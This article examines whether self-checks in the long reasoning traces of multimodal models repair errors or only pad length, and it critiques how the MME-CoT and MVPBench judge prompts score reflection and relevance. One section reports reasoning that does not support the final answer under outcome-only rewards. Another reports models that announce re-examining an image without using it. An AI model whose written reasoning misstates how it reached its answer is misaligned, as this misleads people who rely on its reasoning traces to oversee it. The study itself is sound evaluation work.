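# Measuring whether self-checks in long multimodal reasoning fix errors or only add length

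## Self-checks in visual reasoning and what it means for one to help

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. When given a hard question about a picture, it often writes out its reasoning before it answers. A self-check is a step in that reasoning where the model expresses doubt about, re-examines or verifies something it has already stated, often with a phrase like "wait", "alternatively" or "let me check the figure again". Some self-checks catch a mistake, while others repeat earlier reasoning and only make the answer longer. Both kinds use much the same wording, so telling them apart requires measurement.

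*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical case. The question asks how many puppies in two photographs are sticking out their tongues. Each photograph shows one corgi, and neither has its tongue out. QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that the Qwen team released in December 2024, described both dogs in detail and counted zero in each photograph. Then it wrote "But let's double-check. Maybe there's something I'm missing", described the photographs again, and counted zero again. It also raised the possibility that "each image" might mean the images combined. Its final answer of zero was correct, but QVQ had already reached that answer before expressing any doubt.

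The double-check repaired nothing because there was no error to repair. It added some assurance if the model drew on the photographs a second time, but none if the model only paraphrased its own earlier sentences. The printed text would look the same in either case.

### Traces and the rewards behind them

A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is trained to write long traces, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded behaviour. For mathematics and many image questions, a simple program can set the reward by comparing the final answer with a known correct one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

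A reward of this kind depends on the final answer and on nothing else in the trace. The arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimization, makes the consequence plain. The model writes $k$ traces for the same question, and the method compares each trace's reward with the group's average. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, write the resulting credit for the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ of trace $\tau$ as

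$$A_{\tau,t} = R(\tau) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R(\tau_j)$$

where $R$ is the reward of a whole trace. The position $t$ does not occur on the right-hand side, so every token in a trace gets the same credit. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, six of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.75. Each token in a correct trace then gets +0.25, whether it belongs to the deduction that solved the problem or to a "let me check again" that led nowhere. Over many questions, useful checks should still come out ahead, because traces that contain them succeed more often. But a harmless check that achieves nothing meets no resistance.

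Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show how far a model's reasoning and answer can diverge when only the answer is rewarded. In one of their examples, the trace derives −11 but the final answer is 10. Because 10 matches the answer key, the response earns the full reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a fairly small multimodal model, on this reward and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. They then used a judge model, a language model that reads and labels traces, to identify correct answers whose traces pointed to another conclusion or failed to justify the answer. Without these answers, accuracy went from 47.3% to 47.4%, so nearly the whole gain consisted of correct answers that the written reasoning did not support. The result comes from one model and one training set, and it concerns whole traces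 rather than self-checks alone. Still, it is a good reason not to treat rising accuracy as evidence that the reasoning steps have improved.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) points out that some training tasks with images can be answered correctly without any visual evidence, so rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily teach the model to look at the image.

Developers can also reward the reasoning steps. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome-based rewards, which evaluate only the final answer, from process-based rewards, which also assess the intermediate steps. *Genesis* (2026) applies process-based rewards to image reasoning by scoring steps for logical validity, completeness and consistency. But developers have to define good steps before they can reward them, and it is not obvious what makes a self-check good.

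### What a self-check can do

Jiang and colleagues count a self-check as valid if it correctly points out an earlier mistake or verifies an earlier conclusion with a new insight. They went through 200 of QVQ's answers and sorted the unhelpful self-checks into four types. With the two valid kinds, this makes six possible outcomes.

| What the self-check does | Conclusion before | Conclusion after | Classification by Jiang and colleagues |
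|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs an error | Wrong | Right | Valid |
| Confirms on new grounds | Right | Right | Valid |
| Restates earlier content or methods | Either | Unchanged | Repetition |
| Proposes a new approach and drops it | Either | Unchanged | Incompleteness |
| Adjusts a wrong conclusion, wrongly | Wrong | Wrong | Ineffective reflection |
| Breaks a correct conclusion | Right | Wrong | Interference |

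In a geometry problem from the same benchmark, QVQ corrects one of its own errors. The diagram shows a rectangle ACDF and a triangle FBD with its right angle at B. QVQ first places B on side FD, then writes that this "doesn't make sense" (the triangle's three corners would lie on one line) and withdraws the claim with "maybe B is not on FD". This is a corrective self-check, and the rest of the solution depends on it. Soon after, QVQ proposes doubling the area of one triangle, then finding the overlap directly, then writing equations for the lines, but it carries out none of these plans in the printed passage. Both parts contain a "wait" or an "alternatively", so a count of such words would not distinguish them.

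A confirmatory self-check leaves the earlier conclusion unchanged, but it may still be useful. For example, someone who computes an angle from one triangle and then gets the same value from another has more reason to trust it. A redundant self-check is a confirmatory one that adds neither new evidence nor a new method.

This matters when reading studies that classify self-checks by the answer alone. *First Try Matters* (2025) covers eight models on mathematical datasets. It calls a self-check corrective if the answer goes from wrong to right, and confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong. By that definition, over 90% were confirmatory, and the corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. The 90% figure does not measure how many checks were useless, because the confirmatory group includes second derivations by an independent method as well as plain repetitions and renewed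 endorsements of wrong answers. The classification also misses repairs made before the model has proposed any answer, like the one to point B.

### Soundness, effect and use of the image

Whether a self-check helped is really three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The first question about a self-check is whether it is sound, meaning that what it states is true and follows from the earlier steps. A person or a judge model with the correct solution can decide this by reading. The second question is whether the check changes the answer. Reading is unreliable for this because the model's answer may already be fixed before it writes its doubts. The natural test is to cut the trace off before the check and see what the model answers. The third question is whether the check uses the image, and testing this requires altering the image or looking inside the model.

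The answers to these questions can differ for the same self-check. QVQ's second look at the puppies was accurate but changed nothing. An unsound doubt about a multiple-choice answer might lead a model to switch from a wrong option to the right one by luck. A model may also write a true sentence about a picture by copying from its own earlier description instead of using the picture. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer and had the model continue from a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again". Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking then answered 34.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.8% when it had the new image from the start.

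So a training method that scores well on one of these questions still has to be measured on the others. It could raise the share of sound self-checks without changing accuracy. It could also teach a model to write fewer checks, which would remove a lot of repetition but also a few repairs.

### Why images make this harder

In a text-only problem, a model can check a step against the question, the earlier lines, and the rules of arithmetic or logic. A question about an image also has premises that come from the picture. If a bar in a chart stands at 45 and the model writes 40, the answer will be wrong even if every later calculation is correct. Rereading the trace will not reveal the error, because nothing in the text contradicts the 40.

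Wang and colleagues' title distinguishes two kinds of failure, bad seeing and bad thinking. Textual logic cannot verify steps that report what the image shows, and a wrong final answer does not show which of the two went wrong. *Grounding the Score* (2026) makes the same distinction between visual grounding errors, such as misread values and incorrect relations, and symbolic errors, such as invalid deductions and arithmetic mistakes. It adds that models built to score reasoning steps usually conflate the two, because they score a step as if the visual premises it depends on were reliable.

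Self-checks can likewise re-examine either the reasoning (verbal reflection) or what the image shows (visual reflection). Verbal reflection sometimes exposes a misreading, as in the rectangle example, where the false position of B happened to conflict with the fact that FBD is a triangle. But most misread values, colours and labels are consistent with everything else in the trace, so only another look at the image can expose them.

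The model can, in principle, take that look, because the image remains part of its input while it writes and each new word can draw on it. But it doesn't have to, and *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports that reliance on visual information declines as the trace grows. The paper's own model, Reflection-V, which was trained with an emphasis on visual reflection, sustained that reliance better and could bring in visual details that its earlier text lacked. A visual self-check can therefore be genuine, though the phrase that announces it is only weak evidence that the model used the image again.

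A judge who reads only the trace can't tell whether it describes the image correctly, and neither can a model that rereads only its own text. Scoring visual self-checks therefore requires an independent record of what each image shows.

### The benchmarks

MME-CoT supplies such a record. It consists of 1,130 questions in six domains: mathematics, science, logic, space-time, general scenes, and OCR (reading text in images). Jiang and colleagues drew on fifteen existing datasets and left out questions that require complex theorems or specialised knowledge, to keep the focus on reasoning. There are 837 reasoning questions, which take several steps of inference, and 293 perception questions, which mainly test whether the model recognises what is in the picture. To separate the two types, the team first had GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B answer questions both directly and step by step. Better results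 from step-by-step answers pointed to a reasoning category. Expert annotators then reviewed each question and settled its classification.

Each reasoning question comes with key steps, the intermediate results that a solution must contain. The 3,865 key steps consist of 2,667 conclusions and 1,198 descriptions of relevant parts of the image, or roughly three conclusions and one or two descriptions per question. The puppy question has four key steps. Two describe the photographs, each of which shows one puppy without its tongue out. The third states that no puppy is sticking out its tongue, and the last gives the answer.

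GPT-4o drafted this material with access to the correct answer. Human annotators then used the drafts to work out the key steps, cut these down to the essentials, and wrote their own solutions where GPT-4o had produced nothing reasonable. For problems with several solutions, they had to record every method. They also corrected a separate set of reference descriptions of the images. The result is more dependable than a machine's unaided solution would be, though the drafts may have influenced which steps were counted as key.

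Six metrics build on these annotations and on the answer key: recall and precision for the content of the trace; stability and efficacy, which compare accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning on perception and reasoning questions; relevance rate, for the share of steps that work towards an answer; and reflection quality, the share of self-checks that the judge considers valid. Recall and precision come from comparing the trace with the key steps:

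$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{key steps found in the trace}}{\text{all key steps}} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\text{correct steps in the trace}}{\text{all steps in the trace}}$$

GPT-4o does the matching and labelling. If a question has several solution methods, recall uses the one that best fits the trace. Precision covers only inferences and image descriptions, not background information. A step counts as correct if it matches a key step, or if it is logically valid or describes the image accurately, given the annotations. Low recall therefore means the trace skipped something necessary, and low precision means it contains false statements.

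Neither measure isolates self-checks. In one worked example, the task is to find a side of a triangle from a similar, larger one. Qwen2-VL-7B solves it in a few lines, with a precision of 8/8 and a recall of 5/5. QVQ reaches the same correct length after a long trace that repeatedly renames the triangles and expresses doubt about how the diagram was read, with a precision of 18/19 and a recall of 4/5. These close scores don't reflect most of what a reader would notice about the longer trace, which is how much of it consists of second thoughts and how few of those were needed.

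Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the scores are now a historical baseline, but other researchers have adopted the definitions. *Seeing is Not Reasoning* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MVPBench, a set of 1,211 visual physics examples covering experiments, exam problems, spatial relations and the prediction of moving scenes. The examples pair sequences of images with several valid lines of reasoning. MVPBench's reflection validity rate scores self-checks in nearly the same way as MME-CoT's reflection quality.

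## Scoring whether each self-check is valid

MME-CoT's reflection quality and MVPBench's reflection validity rate both measure the share of a model's self-checks that a judge model accepts as valid. How to interpret this percentage depends on what the judge counts as a self-check, what it accepts as valid, and how the benchmark combines results from hundreds of questions.

### The judge's instructions

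The model is first prompted to answer each question step by step and show all of its intermediate reasoning. GPT-4o then judges the response. Its prompt contains the question, the response and the key steps that human annotators verified. The prompt doesn't include the image, so GPT-4o has to rely on the key steps instead.

Jiang and colleagues tell the judge, GPT-4o, to find steps that correct or reconsider earlier statements. They describe these steps as casting doubt on an earlier conclusion or raising a new thought, and typically beginning with a phrase like "But", "Alternatively", "Maybe I should", "Let me double-check", "Wait" or "Perhaps". GPT-4o summarizes the outcome of each self-check in one sentence and labels the self-check "Correct" or "Wrong". Wrong self-checks also get an error type: repetition, wrong conclusion, incompleteness or other. GPT-4o can list at most 30 self-checks.

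If $R$ is the set of self-checks on the list and $R_{\text{valid}}$ the set of those with the label "Correct", then

$$\text{Reflection quality} = \frac{|R_{\text{valid}}|}{|R|}$$

A trace with ten self-checks on the list, six of them correct, therefore scores 60%.

The prompt is stricter than the paper's definition, which accepts any self-check that correctly points out a mistake or verifies a conclusion with a new insight. The prompt requires a new insight in both cases, and the self-check must also reach an accurate conclusion that agrees with the annotators' key steps, which serve as the ground truth.

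The paper's definition and the prompt give different results when a model identifies a real error but replaces it with another. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 45. A model reads it as 40, writes "wait, the bar ends above the 40 line", and settles on 50. This check is valid under the paper's definition because it correctly points out a mistake, but under the prompt it is a wrong conclusion because 50 doesn't match the annotation. The published scores come from the prompt, so they measure how often a check reached a correct conclusion. A model that often identifies real errors but can't correct them will score badly.

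Neither version defines a "new insight", and this matters most for visual self-checks. When QVQ looked for the puppies' tongues a second time, there was nothing new to find. If a model really does reinspect a photograph and finds the same closed mouth, it can only report the same thing, and a judge who reads the text has good reason to call that repetition. By contrast, a model that derives an angle again from a different triangle produces new text. Confirmatory checks of the reasoning are therefore more likely to count as valid than those of the image, even when both are genuine.

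The prompt for self-checks also has no separate label for a check that the key steps don't cover. When GPT-4o scores precision, it can label a step "Reasonable" if the step is sound but absent from the annotations, whereas for self-checks it can only choose "Correct" or "Wrong". If a model verifies its answer by a method that no annotator wrote down, the label depends on whether GPT-4o interprets "agrees with the ground truth" as "appears in it" or "doesn't contradict it".

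A worked example in MVPBench (Dong et al.), which uses a nearly identical prompt, shows how awkward this scoring can get. The picture shows a thermos, an orange, some baking soda, a spoon and a few other objects, and the question is how to make the orange's peel separate faster. In the reference solution, someone pours water at 85 °C from the thermos into a mug and adds baking soda with the spoon, so that heat and osmotic pressure loosen the peel. The judge listed four self-checks in QVQ's response and accepted one, for a score of 1/4. It accepted the conclusion that heating the orange directly with the thermos is unsafe and impractical, although the hot water in the reference solution comes from that thermos. Among the other three, it rejected the conclusion that heat might make the peel easier to remove, although heat is half of the reference answer.

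Both labels are defensible on a narrow reading, since QVQ never got to the baking soda and the reference solution heats the orange in a mug, not in the thermos. But a more generous judge could have accepted both entries, which would have doubled the score. How reliable GPT-4o's labels are in general is a question for a separate audit. In this example, the problem arises before the labeling, because the question is open-ended and the "ground truth" records only one ingenious way of answering it.

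### The rectangle problem, check by check

The geometry problem in which QVQ withdrew its claim about point B is an easier example of the procedure. ACDF is a rectangle with AC = 200 and CD = 50. Triangles FBD and AEC are congruent, with right angles at B and E. The task is to find the area of the shaded region where they overlap, which is 2,500. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the judge extracted three self-checks from an excerpt of QVQ's response.

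The first is the conclusion that B is not on FD, which the judge accepted. None of the key steps directly gives the position of B, but one states that BAFE is a rectangle, which would be impossible if B lay on side FD. The judge could therefore confirm the correction with a small inference, without seeing the diagram.

In the third entry, QVQ restates the goal of finding the area of the overlap and lists plans that it never carries out in the excerpt. The judge rejected this entry. The stated goal is accurate, but restating it neither exposes an error nor verifies anything.

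The second entry is the hardest of the three. The judge summarised it as the conclusion that the legs of the triangles are equal. QVQ's own text is more specific: it pairs the legs as FB = EC and BD = AE. This pairing is wrong, as a short calculation shows. In the annotated solution, B lies on the top side AC and E lies directly below it on FD. Let $b$ be the distance from A to B. The right angle at B then requires

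$$(b^2 + 50^2) + \big((200-b)^2 + 50^2\big) = 200^2$$

which simplifies to $b^2 - 200b + 2500 = 0$ and gives $b \approx 13.4$, or 186.6 for the mirror image. With $b \approx 13.4$, FB is about 51.8 and EC about 193.2. The correct pairs are FB = AE and BD = EC, which is also what the order of the letters in "FBD" and "AEC" indicates.

A judge who takes the second check to mean "corresponding legs of congruent triangles are equal" can accept it, since that statement is true, and the excerpt then scores 2/3. A judge who tests the equations QVQ wrote must reject it, which lowers the score to 1/3. The one-sentence summary makes the lenient reading more likely because it leaves out the pairing, which is where the error is. In a rerun, it would help to have the judge quote the passage along with each summary, so that a second reader can find the check in the trace and see what the model claimed.

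### Finding the self-checks

The judge has to identify self-checks before it can label them. The rectangle excerpt contains thirteen occurrences of the phrases listed in the prompt: four of "wait", four of "but", three of "perhaps", and one each of "alternatively" and "maybe I should". The judge identified three self-checks, while a program that only counted these phrases would have reported thirteen.

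Most of the difference is legitimate. QVQ writes "E is on FD, perhaps", which hedges a new claim without re-examining anything. Elsewhere, a "but" only continues the argument. The withdrawal about point B alone contains two "waits" and two "buts", because QVQ takes several sentences to get from the doubt to the new conclusion. GPT-4o's reading is clearly better than a word count here, and it uses the phrases in the prompt as hints rather than as a filter.

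Plans are a harder case because the prompt can count a step as a self-check if it raises a new thought, even when it doubts nothing that came before. If the model writes "Alternatively, perhaps I can find the area directly" and then drops that plan, the judge can list it as an incomplete self-check, which lowers the score. Although there's a case for penalising dropped plans somewhere because they lengthen a trace, a self-check score that includes them mixes doubting a result with considering which method to try.

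Other self-checks begin with no such phrase. A model that has solved $x/45 = 1/5$ and found $x = 9$ might simply add "9/45 = 1/5, as required". A competent judge may well list this as a self-check, because the prompt gives the openings only as typical examples, but it's easier to overlook than a sentence that starts with "wait". A model can also use the wording of a self-check before it has anything to check. In its answer to the puppy question, GPT-4o wrote "Upon closer inspection" before it had drawn any conclusion about the first puppy's tongue.

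These errors probably both lower the score, because the list includes abandoned plans, which count as invalid, and misses quiet verifications, many of which would count as valid. A measured 60% would then be somewhat too low for self-checks in the strict sense. Measuring the gap would require a set of traces in which people have marked the self-checks by hand.

The limit of 30 entries could instead inflate the share of self-checks scored as valid. Under the prompt, GPT-4o must include all self-checks but stop at 30, and it has no rule for choosing among them when a trace contains more. Suppose a trace contains 60 self-checks, and the 24 valid ones all come in the first half, before the model starts repeating itself. If GPT-4o lists the first 30, the reported share is 24/30, or 80%, while the true share is 24/60, or 40%. The limit therefore matters most for very long, repetitive traces, which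 are the ones that motivated the measurement.

Relying on wording can also distort comparisons between models. If a developer trains a model on traces that avoid "wait" and "alternatively", the model may still re-examine its work using different words. The judge may then list fewer self-checks, even though the model checks its work as often as before.

### Scores from 2024 and early 2025

Jiang and colleagues judged the self-checks of QVQ, Virgo-72B and Kimi k1.5. QVQ and Virgo-72B were open models, and Virgo-72B came from an attempt to reproduce the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Kimi k1.5 was a closed model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. MVPBench later reported two more scores for QVQ, one with a single image per question and one with the whole image sequence.

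| Model | Benchmark and setting | Share of self-checks judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| QVQ-72B | MME-CoT | 61.7% |
| Virgo-72B | MME-CoT | 60.6% |
| Kimi k1.5 | MME-CoT, sample of 150 questions | 72.2% |
| QVQ-72B | MVPBench, single image | 56.27% |
| QVQ-72B | MVPBench, image sequence | 59.31% |

The judge rejected about four in ten self-checks from QVQ and Virgo. Kimi's result is better but less certain than the others because its sample is small.

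Jiang and colleagues conclude that roughly 40% of the attempts "fail to contribute meaningfully to answer accuracy". This goes beyond what they measured. The judge assessed the content of the traces, including whether each check was correct and drew on something new, but it didn't compare the answer with and without the check.

These results also don't show that the models would have reasoned better without self-checks. The Qwen team developed QVQ by further training Qwen2-VL-72B, which doesn't write such checks. On MME-CoT, QVQ had a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 50.5%, compared with 77.3% and 44.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B. With step-by-step answers, QVQ's accuracy on the reasoning questions was 41.0%, compared with 38.6% for its predecessor. The extra training changed much more than self-checking, so these gains aren't evidence that the checks helped. But they show that a model can write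 better traces than its predecessor even when a large share of its self-checks are wasted.

QVQ's scores of 61.7% on MME-CoT and 56.27% on MVPBench aren't directly comparable, even though they come from the same model and nearly the same prompt. The gap may mean that physical reasoning is harder to check, but the settings that Dong and colleagues list also limit QVQ to 512 new tokens per response, which is only a few hundred words. If the model starts a new approach near that limit, it can't finish it, and the judge will see an incomplete check.

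### How self-checks fail

Jiang and colleagues found four types of failure in QVQ's responses. The most common was ineffective reflection, where the model adjusts a wrong conclusion and is still wrong.

QVQ's most frequent self-check failure was an unsuccessful attempt to fix a real error, rather than needless rechecking of correct work. The model had returned to the right place but lacked what it needed to correct the error. Both kinds of failure add length without fixing anything, but they need different remedies. A developer can reduce repetition by teaching a model to stop sooner. Failed repairs call for better perception or reasoning, because stopping sooner would still leave the answer wrong.

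The finding comes from a single model, and the "most common" of four types need not be a majority. It would be useful to know whether it holds for stronger models, which have fewer errors to repair and so might have a larger proportion of idle repetition. The judge's current labels can't be used to check this because they don't match the four types. The prompt uses "wrong conclusion" for both ineffective reflection, which adds length but does no other harm, and interference, which turns a right conclusion into a wrong one. The automatic procedure therefore gives only a combined total for the two.

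### What the same score can conceal

The judge similarly labels both corrected errors and well-founded confirmations as valid, so six corrections in ten self-checks produce the same score as six confirmations in ten. The table shows three invented models with ten self-checks each.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs an error | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirms on new grounds | 0 | 6 | 6 |
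| Repeats earlier content | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breaks a correct conclusion | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reflection quality | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A's self-checks are clearly worth having. Model B's conclusions would have been the same without its checks, though the confirmations might justify more confidence in the result. Model C would have performed better without checking. Studies of text-only models suggest that the difference between A and B matters in practice, because the large majority of checks in those models leave the answer unchanged.

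The percentage also omits the number of self-checks. Three valid checks out of five and sixty out of a hundred both give 60%, but the first trace contains two failed checks and the second contains forty. This is a serious omission for a question about length, and it is easy to fix by printing the count next to the percentage.

Less obviously, the score depends on how often the model is right in the first place. A valid check has to end in agreement with the key steps, and it's easier to confirm something true than to repair something false. Suppose two models are equally good at checking: each repairs half of the errors that it re-examines, and each finds new grounds for 80% of the correct conclusions that it re-examines. The first model works on hard questions, and half of the conclusions it checks are wrong. Its score is

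$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 65\%$$

The second model is stronger overall, and only a tenth of the conclusions it checks are wrong:

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 80\% = 77\%$$

The two models check equally well, but their scores are twelve points apart. On MME-CoT, Kimi k1.5 led QVQ by about ten points. It also had higher precision, at 92.0% against 80.2%, and Virgo came last on both measures. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but part of Kimi's advantage may be that it had fewer mistakes to deal with.

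A modest change to the judge's output would solve most of this. For every self-check, the judge could also record whether the earlier conclusion was right and whether the later one was. It would then be possible to report two rates: the share of re-examined errors that the model repairs, and the share of re-examined correct conclusions that it breaks. Neither depends on how many errors there were to begin with. (They could still vary with how hard the errors are, so a fair comparison needs the same questions for every model.)

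### Averaging over questions

The formula for reflection quality is unambiguous for a single trace, but it can be applied to a whole benchmark in two ways, which can give very different results. Suppose a model writes one self-check on one question, which is valid, and twelve on another, of which three are valid. Averaging the two questions' scores, 100% and 25%, gives 62.5%. Pooling all the self-checks gives four valid ones out of thirteen, or 30.8%.

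The average by question describes what happens on a typical question, while the pooled share describes a typical self-check. They differ when a model's bad checks cluster in a few long traces, as they would if the model struggles on hard questions and checks briefly and sensibly on easy ones. The average by question will then look much better, but the pooled share will be closer to the experience of a reader who pays for the tokens or waits for the answer.

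The formula is a ratio of two totals, which most naturally suggests pooling, but it fits either reading. Jiang and colleagues' code repository stores the judge's output in one file per question and calculates the scores from these files in a separate step. Anyone who reruns the benchmark can therefore compute both versions without running the judge again, and publishing both would remove the ambiguity.

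An average by question also needs a rule for traces without self-checks, where the formula becomes 0/0. One can leave out these questions or assign them a value, and the choice affects the average. If a model writes self-checks on 80 of 100 questions and averages 55% on those, its overall average is 55% if the other 20 are left out and 64% if they are counted as 100%.

### The score of 100 for models that don't check

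Most models on MME-CoT wrote no self-checks that counted, so the problem affects each of those models as a whole. Jiang and colleagues assign a reflection quality of 100 to models incapable of reflection. Eleven of the fourteen models in their table received this score without the judge assessing any self-checks.

The rationale for the convention is that reflection quality is part of the benchmark's efficiency evaluation, and a model that never checks its work wastes no words on bad checks. But the assigned score appears in the same column as the measured ones. The project's public leaderboard, *Benchmarking Chain-of-Thought in Large Multimodal Models for Reasoning Quality, Robustness, and Efficiency*, lists GPT-4o at 100.0 directly below Kimi k1.5 at 72.2. A reader who doesn't know the convention will think GPT-4o's self-checks never fail.

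This also affects the efficiency score, which is the average of reflection quality and relevance rate. Virgo-72B and InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, an open model without self-checks, both have a relevance rate of 90.6, but their efficiency scores are 75.3 and 95.3. The scores differ because Virgo's reflection quality was measured at 60.6, while InternVL's was assigned a value of 100. Kimi k1.5 has the third-best relevance rate of the fourteen models but ranks twelfth in efficiency. Mulberry, a small open model, has the worst relevance rate, 79.0, but its efficiency score of 89.5 is higher than Kimi's.

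The three models that write self-checks take the last three places, which was close to inevitable. A model whose checks are valid 60% of the time needs a relevance rate forty points higher to match a model that writes no checks and is assigned 100 for reflection quality. The ranking therefore mostly reflects which models check themselves at all. QVQ's scores are another reason to use the components instead of the efficiency score. Its published efficiency score is 67.9, but its relevance rate of 83.7 and reflection quality of 61.7 average 72.7.

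The convention also requires someone to decide which models are incapable of reflection. This is uncontroversial for GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL, but less clear for Mulberry, whose own paper's title describes it as having "o1-like reasoning and reflection". Mulberry still has a score of 100. Perhaps it wrote no recognisable self-checks on these questions, but then a dash would be more accurate, together with the number of self-checks the judge found.

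### Hidden traces and the case of o3

On MVPBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has a reflection validity rate of 99.52% with single images, but the judge can't see the doubts and second thoughts in o3's hidden reasoning. OpenAI shows users only the final response and, in some products, a summary of the reasoning. Only months earlier, four in ten of QVQ's self-checks were invalid, and o3's score isn't good evidence that OpenAI has practically eliminated such failures.

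Several of Dong and colleagues' results support the mundane explanation. InternVL3-78B, a general-purpose open model, has the same rate as o3, 99.52%, and GPT-4o has 99.39%. Nearly all the models without long reasoning traces score between 99% and 100%. So o3's score is typical of responses with hardly any visible self-checks.

The other scores for o3 also make the literal reading hard to believe. The judge rated 75.29% of its steps as correct. Dong and colleagues combine this step accuracy with the correctness of the final answer in a weighted score, 70% for the steps and 30% for the answer, and o3's combined score is 59.11. Working backwards,

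$$\frac{59.11 - 0.7 \times 75.29}{0.3} \approx 21$$

so o3 gave the correct final answer to only about 21% of the questions. A valid self-check must reach a conclusion that agrees with the ground truth. A model that gets a quarter of its steps and nearly four fifths of its answers wrong is very unlikely to be right in 99.5% of its second thoughts.

The scores suggest that the rate is averaged over questions, with a question counted as 100% if the response contains no self-checks. Dong and colleagues set the rate to 100 for models that lack reflection, as MME-CoT does, but the general-purpose models have 99.26, 99.43 or 99.92, so the judge evidently processed their responses too and occasionally rejected something. MVPBench has 1,211 questions. If a model gets 0% on one question and 100% on all the others because they contain no self-checks, its average is 1,210/1,211, or 99.92%, which is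 the score of InternVL3-78B-Instruct. Dong and colleagues tested two more closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, on only 100 questions, and their single-image scores are 92.00% and 86.00%. An average over 100 questions would be a whole number if most questions counted as 100% and the rest as 0%, whereas a rate pooled over all self-checks would be one only by coincidence.

This evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the score is averaged by question and that a response without self-checks counts as fully valid. If so, the judge's rejections in o3's responses add up to the equivalent of about six questions out of 1,211. The same rule would also raise QVQ's score. If a fifth of its responses contained no self-checks, its 56.27% would correspond to only about 45% on the questions where it did check itself.

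Researchers can learn little about a model's hidden reasoning by having the judge score a summary of the trace, where the developer offers one. The summarizer decides which doubts to keep, and a good summary leaves out false starts first. Researchers can use a judge to score self-checks only if they have the complete trace, which in practice means open models or access from the developer. For any other model, they should treat a validity rate close to 100% as a missing value until someone reports how many self-checks the judge found.

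## Scoring whether each step is relevant

MME-CoT's other efficiency metric, the relevance rate, covers every step in a trace, while reflection quality covers only the self-checks. The padding it finds is mainly descriptions of parts of the image that have nothing to do with the question. It misses most redundant self-checks because they count as relevant.

### How the judge scores a trace

GPT-4o receives the question and the model's response, and splits the response into at most 40 steps. Each step should contain a single conclusion and belong to one of three types. An image description reports only what is directly visible. A logical inference derives something new. Background information covers outside knowledge and the context of the question, including opening remarks like "let's analyze each image step by step". GPT-4o then marks each step as relevant or irrelevant. A step is relevant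 if at least 75% of its content relates to the attempt to solve the problem.

A step is relevant if it's an attempt at the question, even if it contains a fallacy or misstates a fact. The judge therefore doesn't need the annotators' key steps, and the prompt leaves them out. It also leaves out the image, so GPT-4o has to decide from the text alone whether a visual detail matters. This is often easy. In the prompt's example, the question is how many cars are present, so a step about the road or a building is irrelevant.

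The raw score $r$ is the share of steps that the judge marks as relevant. Jiang and colleagues then rescale it with a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 0.8:

$$r = \frac{\text{relevant steps}}{\text{all steps}} \qquad \text{Relevance rate} = \frac{r - \alpha}{1 - \alpha} = \frac{r - 0.8}{0.2}$$

A trace scores 1 if all its steps are relevant, 0 if 80% are, and below 0 if fewer than 80% are. This is presumably meant to spread out raw scores that would otherwise all be close to 100%. The puppy question shows how strong the effect is.

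| Model | Relevant steps | Raw share | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6 of 6 | 100% | 1.00 |
| QVQ-72B | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 8 | 75% | −0.25 |

Qwen2-VL-7B mentions only the puppies and their tongues. GPT-4o also mentions an orange blanket and a purple background, which are irrelevant to the question. Two irrelevant steps are enough to bring the score of a correct eight-step answer below zero. Each irrelevant step matters much less in a longer trace. One gives a score of 0.17 in a six-step trace and 0.875 in a forty-step trace.

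### Why redundant checks count as relevant

GPT-4o and QVQ each have two irrelevant steps, but QVQ scores higher because it has nine relevant steps to GPT-4o's six. Three of QVQ's eleven steps repeat earlier work. One double-checks both photographs, another reconsiders what "each image" means, and the last restates the final answer. All three count as relevant under the prompt's rules, so this redundant checking raised QVQ's score on an efficiency metric. Without those steps, QVQ would have six relevant steps out of eight and the same score as GPT-4o, −0.25.

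This follows from the prompt, which lists planning, summarizing, verifying, confirming a conclusion and restating information from the question as relevant behaviour. The prompt also has the rule "Repeating previous relevant steps are also considered relevant." If a model counted the tongues ten times, the repeats would therefore be as relevant as the first count.

The metric also misses the other ways self-checks fail. If a model proposes a new approach and drops it, the proposal counts as planning. If it replaces one wrong conclusion with another, or a correct conclusion with a wrong one, the step still counts as an attempt at the question, because the metric doesn't score correctness. So a self-check can fail in any of the four ways Jiang and colleagues identified in QVQ's answers without lowering the relevance rate.

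The instructions for splitting the trace forbid duplicate content across steps, so GPT-4o may merge several repetitions into one step. It did something like this with QVQ's double-check, which takes up five sentences in the trace but appears as a single step in the judge's list. Merging keeps the repetitions from inflating the score, but it also means the list doesn't show that they occurred.

Some repetition does lower the relevance rate. Two small models, Mulberry and LLaVA-OV-7B, kept repeating words on certain types of question, and the judge marked this as irrelevant. But most redundant self-checks are well-formed sentences that confirm an earlier result, and the judge may not mark those as irrelevant.

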